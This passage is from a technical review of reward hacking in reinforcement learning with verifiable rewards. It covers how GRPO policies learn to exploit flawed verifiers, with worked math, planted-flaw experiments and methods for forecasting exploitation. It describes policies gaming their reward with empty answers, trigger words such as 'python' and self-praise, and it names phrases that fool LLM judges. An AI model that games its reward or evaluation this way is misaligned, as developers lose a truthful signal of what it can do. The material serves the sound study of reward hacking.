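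Small changes in wording also matter. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted "Let me solve it step by step." on 42.8% of GSM8K questions and "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0%. Neither phrase was among the original ten, so a filter that blocked only those ten would have missed both.

Sample size also limits what a fixed test can show. If a verifier accepts a response on none of 471 problems, its true acceptance rate for that response could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That is small, but a training run can involve millions of responses, and the problems on which the verifier fails may have something in common.

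These tests can also exaggerate the danger, because they replace the whole response with a misleading string. Li, Wu and Liu ran a more realistic test that kept an incorrect solution and added a short misleading string to the end. They used a larger set of strings, which had fooled most general-purpose judges on more than 90% of questions when used as complete responses. When added to a wrong solution, the strings succeeded at most 23% of the time against the Qwen and Gemma judges and 27.5% against a small Llama model. Li, Wu and Liu call the replacement test a worst-case diagnostic and say it does not estimate how often a policy would produce such responses. But a policy can reach the worst case, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did when it stopped writing solutions altogether.

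Rates measured in a fixed test can carry over to training quite well for the responses the test includes. Lyu and colleagues used the same prompts and settings in both, and in the first ten training steps the judges accepted the known patterns at rates close to those in the fixed test. The rates are less certain for the policy's other responses, which change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of responses. They cite one verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Fixed tests may therefore understate how often a policy will find exploitable false positives.

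## Why a rare accepted error can take over training

A policy rarely gives empty answers at the start of training, but by the end of some runs nearly all its answers are empty. The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this change. The numbers worked through here are illustrative, not measurements from real runs.

### One group of eight responses

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem. The verifier accepts two correct responses and an empty one, and rejects the other five. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are

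$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} = +1.29, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} = -0.77$$

The empty response has the same advantage as each correct one. Each of its tokens may also get a larger update, because the original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token has more weight in a shorter response.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general formula. If the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the group, then

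$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

An accepted response therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are accepted. If the problem had been too hard for the policy and the empty response had been the only one accepted, its advantage would have been +2.65, about twice as large. If the checker had rejected the empty response too, all eight responses would have been rejected and the group would have provided no training signal. On problems the policy can't solve, false positives may be the only responses it learns from.

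### Solving against triggering

A simple model extends this to a whole run. Suppose the policy can either try to solve the problem, which earns a reward with probability $s$, or write the trigger, which the verifier accepts with probability $f$. Let $x$ be the share of responses that contain the trigger.

Take one attempt and one trigger from the same group. GRPO favours one over the other only if their rewards differ. The trigger alone earns a reward with probability $f(1-s)$, and the attempt alone with probability $s(1-f)$. The difference is

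$$f(1-s) - s(1-f) = f - s$$

On average, then, training makes the trigger more common only if $f$ is greater than $s$. It doesn't matter how rare the trigger is at first, as long as it sometimes appears.

Its rarity does affect how fast it spreads. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how GRPO moves probability between correct and wrong responses. For attempts and triggers, the same equation becomes

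$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{f-s}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. One factor of $x(1-x)$ appears because GRPO can compare the strategies only when both turn up in a group. The other appears because an update to the model's internal scores hardly changes a probability that is close to 0 or 1.

With $f = 0.9$ and $s = 0.4$, growth is slow at first and then abrupt. If the trigger's share took 900 steps to rise from 0.1% to 1%, it would take about 95 more to reach 10% and then about 24 more to reach 90%. This would look like the sudden onset in Huang and colleagues' runs, although the curve would be similar if the policy first produced the exploit late in training.

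The exact shape of the growth depends on the assumptions. Rad and colleagues also analyse updates that limit how far the policy moves from its previous version. The equation then contains $x(1-x)$ instead of its square, and each tenfold increase in the trigger's share takes about the same time while the trigger is rare. Neither version includes chance. At a share of 0.01%, a step with 8,192 responses would contain the trigger less than once on average, so the start of growth would depend largely on chance.

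Hard problems favour the trigger because $s$ is low. For a rare trigger that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, the average advantage over a real attempt in a large group is $(f-s)/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Trigger's average advantage over an attempt |
|---|---|
| 70% | −0.22 |
| 50% | +0.20 |
| 30% | +0.65 |
| 10% | +1.67 |

All problems update the same weights, so a trigger that works on any problem can be reinforced on the hard ones and then spread to the easy ones. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can make this worse. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 45% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts a trigger 25% of the time on both. Without the division, the trigger's disadvantage on the easier problems cancels its advantage on the harder ones. With the division, in groups of eight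 that contain one trigger, the trigger's average advantage over an attempt to solve the problem is about −0.43 on the easier problems and +0.57 on the harder ones, so the trigger spreads. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems in their training runs.

### When the policy improves in time

The model so far keeps the success rate $s$ fixed, but training is meant to raise it. If $s$ rises above $f$ while the policy is still making real attempts, solving becomes the better strategy and the trigger starts to disappear.

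In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this idea by training a small Qwen model on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. When it didn't follow, the model could bluff by saying that it did, which always earned a fixed reward. It could also answer honestly by listing everything that did follow, which earned a larger reward if the list was right. The bluff acts like a trigger that the checker always accepts, although the researchers deliberately built it into the reward.

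The first reward settings made an honest answer worth 95% as much as a bluff on average. In all four runs, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps, while the success rate of honest answers rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. In four control runs, honest answers earned the larger reward at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, so getting better at the puzzles did not increase the reward. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing.

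The model had little room to recover. It collapsed when an honest answer was worth 80% as much as a bluff, even though the reward still checked its lists. A policy that solves 40% of its problems is therefore unlikely to improve enough to avoid collapse when a trigger works 90% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov also found that, before reinforcement learning, an update on puzzles where the conclusion followed changed the model's verdict on the other puzzles about as much as an update on those other puzzles did. This supports the idea that a habit can spread from hard problems to easy ones. But the habit was a one-word verdict at the start of the answer, which may spread more easily than a longer exploit.

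### Random errors and their limit

For random errors, the theory depends only on the familiar factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, also called Youden's index. It equals the verifier's acceptance rate for correct responses minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Rad and colleagues show that if $w$ is the share of wrong responses, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

The share of wrong responses falls during training when $J$ is above 0, stays the same when $J$ is 0, and rises when $J$ is below 0. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

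To test this, one experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit test results at fixed rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 steps.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
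| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The speed fits less well. A $J$ of −0.1 should do damage slowly, but it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues note that the training software gave no reward to responses that reached the length limit. If failing policies wrote longer responses, this rule would have rejected more correct work and lowered $J$ further. The theory also predicts that every run with $J$ above 0 eventually reaches the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to test that.

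$J$ is much less useful when the verifier's errors depend on the response. Suppose a verifier judges every real attempt correctly but accepts an empty response 90% of the time. If 40% of real attempts are correct and 0.1% of responses are empty, the false positive rate is only about 0.15% and $J$ is about 0.998, which is nearly perfect. But in the two-strategy model the empty response takes over, because the verifier accepts it 90% of the time and accepts real attempts only 40% of the time.

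Measuring $J$ again during training wouldn't clearly reveal the problem. As empty responses become more common, the false positive rate climbs toward 90% and $J$ falls toward 0.1, but $J$ stays above 0 because the verifier still accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. Training still favors empty responses because the policy can't reliably produce correct ones. Its attempts are correct 40% of the time, while empty responses earn a reward 90% of the time.

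Rad and colleagues predict that if the verifier's errors are random and $J$ is above 0, the remaining wrong responses become more evenly spread. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the wrong answers instead converged on one phrase. When this happens, the verifier's errors are probably not random.

Systematic errors don't always spread, however. The weak programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) had a $J$ above 0, and the programs they wrongly accepted did not become more common, as the theory predicts. But these programs became rarer in only one of the three families tested, although the theory predicts they will eventually disappear in all three. The undeserved reward was also less evenly spread than the average suggests. Nearly half went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

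### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Mroueh analysed the policy that GRPO would reach if every update fully maximised its objective, including a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For a given problem, this policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every accepted response by one factor, which raises it, and that of every rejected response by another, which lowers it. The total probability of an accepted response ends up higher than it started, unless it was 0 or 1. Mroueh had correct answers in mind, but the proof requires only that the reward be 0 or 1, so it applies equally to false positives.

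Because the factor is the same for all accepted responses, training doesn't change the ratio of correct to empty ones. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and gives an accepted empty response 0.1% of the time, correct responses outnumber empty ones 200 to 1 both before and after training. If it solves a harder problem only 0.001% of the time, empty responses outnumber correct ones 100 to 1, so nearly every accepted response to that problem is empty after training.

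This analysis predicts the direction of change better than its speed. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, a single idealised update would raise an acceptance rate of 1% to almost 100%. In Mroueh's experiment with the same coefficient, training raised a small Qwen model's average success on school arithmetic only from 21% to 37.5%. The analysis also treats each problem separately, so it can't show an exploit spreading from one problem to another.

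Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the training reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. Let $a$ now be the share of all responses that it accepts, and $h$ the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $a(1-h)$, which falls when

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

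The left side is the correctness lost when a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained when the verifier accepts more responses. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 36% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 50% and the wrong share rises to 20%, 40% of all responses are correct and the policy has improved. If the wrong share rises to 30%, only 35% are correct, even though the reward has increased by the same amount.

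Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the wrong share. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more training reinforces them. Second, changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely. In a simple model with one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, the more common of the two accepted responses gains probability faster, even though both earn the same reward. But under Mroueh's idealised policy, their ratio stays fixed. The starting proportions matter in both analyses, which is another reason why hard problems are risky.

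Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment doesn't show that such a gap would arise unprompted, because the researchers had taught the model the exploit beforehand and every prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits.

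### Penalties, clipping and groups without a signal

The optional penalty for moving away from the starting policy, known as a KL penalty, is weaker against rare triggers than it might seem. If the starting policy writes a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, and the penalty has coefficient $\beta$, switching entirely from attempts to the trigger raises the penalised reward if

$$f - s > \beta \ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

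With $f = 0.9$, $s = 0.4$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the policy gains 0.5 in reward and loses only 0.07 to the penalty. Even if the trigger initially appears in one response in a million, the loss is 0.14. This may explain why the same coefficient didn't prevent Zhao and colleagues' run from failing, although their normalised rewards make the comparison inexact.

A much larger KL coefficient would protect against accepted errors, but it would also stop the policy from learning much, because the penalty limits movement toward better solutions as well as toward exploits. Under Moya and colleagues' bounds, a policy that starts with 40% of its responses accepted would need a coefficient of about 30 to guarantee that accepted errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points. With a moderate coefficient, the policy settles somewhere between its starting point and complete collapse.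 Rad and colleagues derive such a balance for random errors with $J$ below 0.

GRPO uses clipping to limit how much one update can gain from changing a probability. Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping, and Rad and colleagues show that it doesn't change the direction of training when the steps are small. Clipping could slow down an exploit, but probably not by much. With a limit of 20% per update, a trigger could still grow from 0.1% to 50% of responses in about 34 updates.

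Groups in which every response gets the same verdict help an exploit spread early in training and persist later. Early on, they keep the updates from reflecting how often the policy fails. If the policy can't solve a problem but 1% of its responses contain a trigger that the checker accepts, about 92% of its groups of eight contain only rejections and teach it nothing. The other 8% all reward the trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out the groups without a signal. If the training system replaces those with new groups, groups that reward the trigger make up a larger part of each update.

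Later, identical verdicts can leave the policy stuck. In one experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it accepted nearly all wrong answers, and learning stalled because almost every response earned the same reward. A fully collapsed policy is harder to recover. If it writes the same empty response eight times, a consistent verifier gives all eight the same verdict, so training doesn't push the policy away from the exploit. If real attempts have fallen to 0.1% of responses, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight contains one. Even when that attempt is correct, it earns no advantage if the verifier also accepts the seven empty responses in its group.

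## Experiments that plant a known flaw in the checker

Researchers can avoid having to work out a real checker's flaws by choosing a task that a program can mark exactly, adding one flaw to the program, and training a policy against the flawed version. The exact version still scores every response, so they know the true accuracy throughout. They can also repeat the run without the flaw to see what the flaw caused. Neither was possible in accidental failures such as Zhao and colleagues' "Thought Process:" run.

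### One task, many flawed checkers

The broadest experiment of this kind is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which uses sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 problems, with four responses to each, and no problem appeared twice, so the models couldn't improve by memorising answers.

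The table gives the share of attempts that were correct on 500 further problems, in percent.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
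| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random checker errors, the policy usually improved more slowly than with an exact checker but ended at a similar level. The clear exception was OLMo when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, which left it 13.5 points short of that level. Theory predicts that it would have caught up eventually, but the 500-step run was too short to test this.

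The two kinds of random error in the table leave the same share of the true signal ($J = 0.5$). Wrong rejections hurt OLMo more, while wrong acceptances hurt Qwen slightly more, so these runs don't show which kind is worse.

Consistent rejections also tended only to delay learning, because the policies found ways around them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its responses. Both still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their accuracy eventually rose. A policy could not avoid rejection this way if the checker rejected every answer to a whole class of problems.

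### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

The "Certainly" and "python" checkers had the same kind of flaw, and both models learned to exploit it. The damage depended on what else the models wrote along with the word. They put "Certainly" at the start of an ordinary solution and usually continued with sound arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

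Once nearly every response contained "Certainly", nearly every response earned a reward, so there was little left to learn from. Qwen's accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. It could still solve 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, almost the same as the 91.0% after clean training, but it had not become reliable. Training with "python" destroyed an ability the model already had, reducing the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 86.2% to 4.0%.

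The checker that caused this collapse wrongly accepted very few responses at the start. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds and with two other training algorithms. Accuracy varied, but the "python" flaw still led to collapse and the "Certainly" flaw to a plateau. A shorter test on a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the flaw did not exist. The harm a flawed checker does can therefore depend on which model is being trained.

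The trigger also has to work often enough. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy began to fall, then recovered after about step 100. One likely reason is that the checker always accepted correct answers, so they earned more reward on average than wrong answers containing the word. When the trigger worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact checker.

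This fits the simple comparison between a trigger's acceptance rate and the policy's success rate. Both models initially solved about a fifth of the problems, so a trigger that worked half the time should have earned more reward at first than trying to solve them. The trigger was apparently too rare to spread before the models could earn more by solving the problems.

### Frequency and conditional advantage

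To learn what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how triggers related to correct answers before training. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and computed each response's advantage with the exact checker. A trigger's conditional advantage is the average over the responses that contain it:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that contain the trigger, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are their advantages under the exact checker. A positive value means responses with the trigger are more often correct than other responses to the same problems.

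The researchers then planted 51 different three-word phrases as triggers in separate OLMo runs. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and phrases with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually died out. The paper gives an example of each type:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Frequency × advantage | Final accuracy |
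|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. The phrase "to the result" appears in ordinary descriptions of addition, so the policy could use it constantly and still do the sum.

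Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* names these two factors but doesn't multiply them, and in the examples the product predicts the results poorly. The best result came from a slightly negative product and the worst from one only about twice as negative, while both positive products gave middling results. The factors are more useful separately, because frequency helps determine whether the trigger spreads, and conditional advantage helps determine what happens to accuracy if it does.

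Gupta and Joshi also attribute the failure of the half-working "python" trigger to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on true correctness, so it does not change with how often the checker rewards the trigger. That frequency has to count as a third factor.

It is harder to explain why "let me verify" did not spread, because the checker accepted it every time. It should have spread if only acceptance rates mattered. Training reinforces all of the text in an accepted response, and these three words are a small part of it, so most of the reward may have gone to the rest. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare triggers, because every phrase tested appeared in at least 5% of the initial responses.

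An experiment with approximate answers gives another reason not to rely on the initial error rate. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, training reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the policy to aim consistently too high or too low, whereas the wider range only allowed it to be inaccurate.

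### Wrong answers that work on many problems

"Certainly" and "python" worked on every problem, but many real errors, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, apply to only one. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) varied how many problems an error applied to while keeping the error rate fixed. Their policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

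For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from none to all 64. Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. After training, that share averaged 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%.

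Shared weights explain the difference. When the checker rewards a wrong answer on one problem, the update also makes that answer somewhat more likely on other problems. Training on those problems then makes the answer less likely if the checker rejects it there, and reinforces it if the checker accepts it. The researchers tested this by giving each problem its own parameters, which removed nearly all of the effect.

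The result supports the earlier explanation of why wrong reference answers caused a gradual loss in Zhu and Kang's experiments while an empty phrase took over Zhao and colleagues' run. But individual runs varied widely around the averages. With the shared wrong answer, one of the ten runs collapsed, while the median run ended with a smaller share of wrong answers than it started with. When the learning rate was tripled, the shared error grew in all ten runs. The risk depends on how many problems the checker accepts an error on, but the training settings can determine whether the error grows or shrinks.

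### Using a trusted checker some of the time

An exact or highly accurate checker may require too many resources to use on every response. Developers could instead use it for some steps or some responses, and rely on the flawed checker for the rest.

Using the exact checker for some steps reduces how often a trigger is rewarded. Suppose a trigger always fools the flawed checker and always comes with a wrong answer. If one step in ten uses the exact checker, the trigger is still rewarded 90% of the time, more often than most policies can be rewarded for correct answers. If every second step uses the exact checker, the trigger is rewarded 50% of the time, and a policy that learns the task can exceed that. The runs in which "python" worked only half the time suggest that alternating the checkers could prevent collapse, although a trigger that fails at random may not have the same effect as one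 that fails on every second step.

The trigger could still survive, because an exact checker accepts correct answers even when they contain it. The flaw could become a problem again if developers stopped using the exact checker later in training.

In the digit-replacement task where the checker read only the last two digits, Moya and colleagues obtained trusted verdicts on a random sample of individual accepted responses. They used the errors they found to calculate a correction to each update that makes those errors less likely, then removed any part of the correction that would slow the growth of the reward. If the checker accepts every correct answer, a fall in accepted errors must then be matched by a rise in correct answers.

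With ordinary GRPO, 2.2% of test responses were correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when the researchers checked every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Sparse checking probably worked so well because the policy always used the same planted exploit, copying a misleading hint from the prompt. If a policy had many unrelated exploits, each check would do less to correct it.

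Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee such a correction from the flawed checker's verdicts alone. If the checker accepts two answers and only one is right, the training records are the same whichever one it is. The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be the wrong one. People know that a lone bracket is not a solution, but using that knowledge means adding a trusted check.

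### Eight biases planted in a language model judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language model judge, unlike the simple programs in the experiments so far. The judge scored open-ended answers against rubrics. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gave a normal score from 0 to 1, and a second copy looked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found that feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total and recorded the normal score separately.

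Researchers planted four biases in each of two tasks, answering medical questions and following instructions. The biases favoured particular words, a fixed format, a warm or polite tone, and praise for the response itself. The researchers placed the onset of exploitation at the step where the bonus for the favoured feature had clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common among top-scoring responses. Because the cut-offs were arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

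| Planted bias | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | Instructions | Not exploited | – |
| Format | Medical | Not exploited | – |

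The odds ratio measures how closely each feature was tied to good work in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Let $g$ be the share of good responses (those with a normal score above 0.5) that have the feature, and $b$ the share of the other responses that have it. Then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{g\,(1 - b)}{b\,(1 - g)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means good and bad responses have the feature equally often. If 10% of bad responses praised themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean about 5.6% of good ones did.

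Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature it rewards often appears in good responses. As training makes good responses more common, the feature spreads with them until the policy produces it often enough to learn from the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker responses, so learning the task initially discouraged it. This link between a feature and response quality plays a role similar to that of conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments.

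The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Only six runs have an onset, and the two very late onsets both involve self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain them. The researchers also varied the bonus size for two biases, format in the instruction task and particular words in the medical task, and measured the odds ratios over 30 and 60 steps. Format had the higher ratio in five of the six comparisons, yet the policy always exploited it later than the words. Both the task and the bias differ between these runs, but the odds ratio alone doesn't predict the order of exploitation.

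The delay for format may be partly because the format was harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. The format also spread slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses regardless of the bonus size. But a larger bonus did make onset earlier for both biases. For particular words in the medical task, onset moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 70 with a bonus of 1.

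Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the relevant features were too rare in those tasks. Few people end a response to an instruction with a blessing, or answer a complicated medical question in a rigid format. The policy might have found both biases with more training, so the runs don't show that these biases are safe.

Although it began late, self-praise lowered performance the most on both tasks. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, the policy scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 31.7 before training. On the medical benchmark, the scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8, in the same order.

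The "true" score is less certain here than in arithmetic because it comes from a language model, which has its own biases. In a small check, it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095. This uncertainty hardly affects the onsets, which depend on the bonus and the planted feature, but it makes it harder to tell how far response quality fell.

### How well planted flaws represent real ones

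The tasks with the most reliable answers also tend to be the simplest. Few developers would train a model only to add decimals, and the training runs were small. A policy improves more slowly on harder tasks, so there is a longer period in which a trigger can earn more reward than trying to solve the problem. The planted flaws are also more consistent than those of real judges. "Python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas GPT-4o and other real judges accept the same empty response on some problems and reject it on others.

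These experiments are also limited because researchers choose the flaws by hand. The experiments show what happens if a checker favours "python" or self-praise, but not how many real checkers have such a weakness. Researchers may also choose flaws they expect a policy to find, or help the policy find them. Li, Pandey and Chen, for example, put a small share of the wrong answers into their model's initial training data.

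The damage from a known flaw can vary widely. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. An exact program identified which features of the request mattered. A flawed checker rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The models learned to cite nearly every feature. In one run, the flawed checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

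In the original setup, this flaw lowered the true score by an average of 0.218 compared with training on the exact reward. The researchers then repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several other changes. The flaw lowered the true score in all ten of these runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller effect.

Real checkers can also have several flaws, which may interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejected English with the one that accepted "Certainly", giving the rejection priority when both applied. This only delayed training for Qwen, which answered in Chinese and so gained little from "Certainly", but OLMo collapsed completely.

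## Forecasting exploitation before training starts

Before a long training run, developers want to know which of the judge's flaws the policy will find and how much damage will follow. Two papers from November 2026 propose ways to estimate this. Lyu and colleagues measure both the judge and the starting policy to predict which trigger the policy will exploit first. Arunkumar and colleagues focus on the judge and predict what kind of failure it will cause.

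### Acceptance multiplied by frequency

Training can reinforce a trigger only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get the trigger's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the trigger, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step from the trigger at the start of training.

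In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's responses merely asserted that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, so with 256 responses per step its exposure was 3.33. The judge accepted another trigger, which promised a proof by unnamed theorems, on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.35. A fixed test of the judge would rank the promised proof as more dangerous, yet the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim.

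Lyu and colleagues tested three hypotheses: that a policy first exploits the trigger with the highest exposure, that exploitation is more likely on hard problems, and that it is more likely when the policy writes the trigger more often at the start of training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. A judge supplied the only reward, and a rule-based checker scored the same responses without affecting training.

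The main experiment used four judges: the fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues' policy had exploited, the same model before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the smallest xVerify. The researchers used three more judges (general-verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) to test whether the results carried over. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. The researchers counted a trigger as exploited if the share of wrong but accepted responses of that type was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row.

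### Without help, the policy exploited nothing

The original policy almost never wrote any of the 14 triggers. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from it, more than two training runs' worth, and found 19 that matched one. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the triggers' combined exposure would have been below 0.03. The lowest exposure of any trigger that a policy exploited in the main experiment was 1.92, about 70 times higher.

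Training runs without added triggers confirmed that this was too rare to matter within 300 steps. Against the fine-tuned verifier, the policy wrote five such responses out of 76,800 and exploited none of them. Three control runs against the vulnerable Qwen2.5-Math judge also ended without exploitation. So a judge that accepts an empty answer on most problems can do no visible harm in a short run with a small policy.

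To test their forecast, the researchers had to make the triggers more common. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with triggers. Each trigger made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers trained three versions of the policy so that every trigger appeared once at each level. The judge's acceptance rates stayed the same, so the researchers could isolate the effect of frequency. But about a quarter of the examples were triggers, far more than a developer would expect in ordinary training data.

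### Which trigger the policy exploited first

There were 36 main runs, including the three controls. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of them, and in all 12 it began with the trigger that had the highest exposure. Ranking triggers by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in six of the 12, and ranking them by how often the policy used them would have done so in two. In five runs, the exploited trigger ranked first on neither measure.

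Exposure had a smaller advantage over acceptance alone in predicting whether the policy would exploit a trigger at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited trigger above an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, against 93.7% for acceptance. Both measures scored highly because the judge hardly ever accepts most triggers, which makes them easy to rule out. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses gave the correct ranking in 37.9% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

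In a further test, Lyu and colleagues added only two triggers, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which the policy wrote one trigger more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Trigger | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
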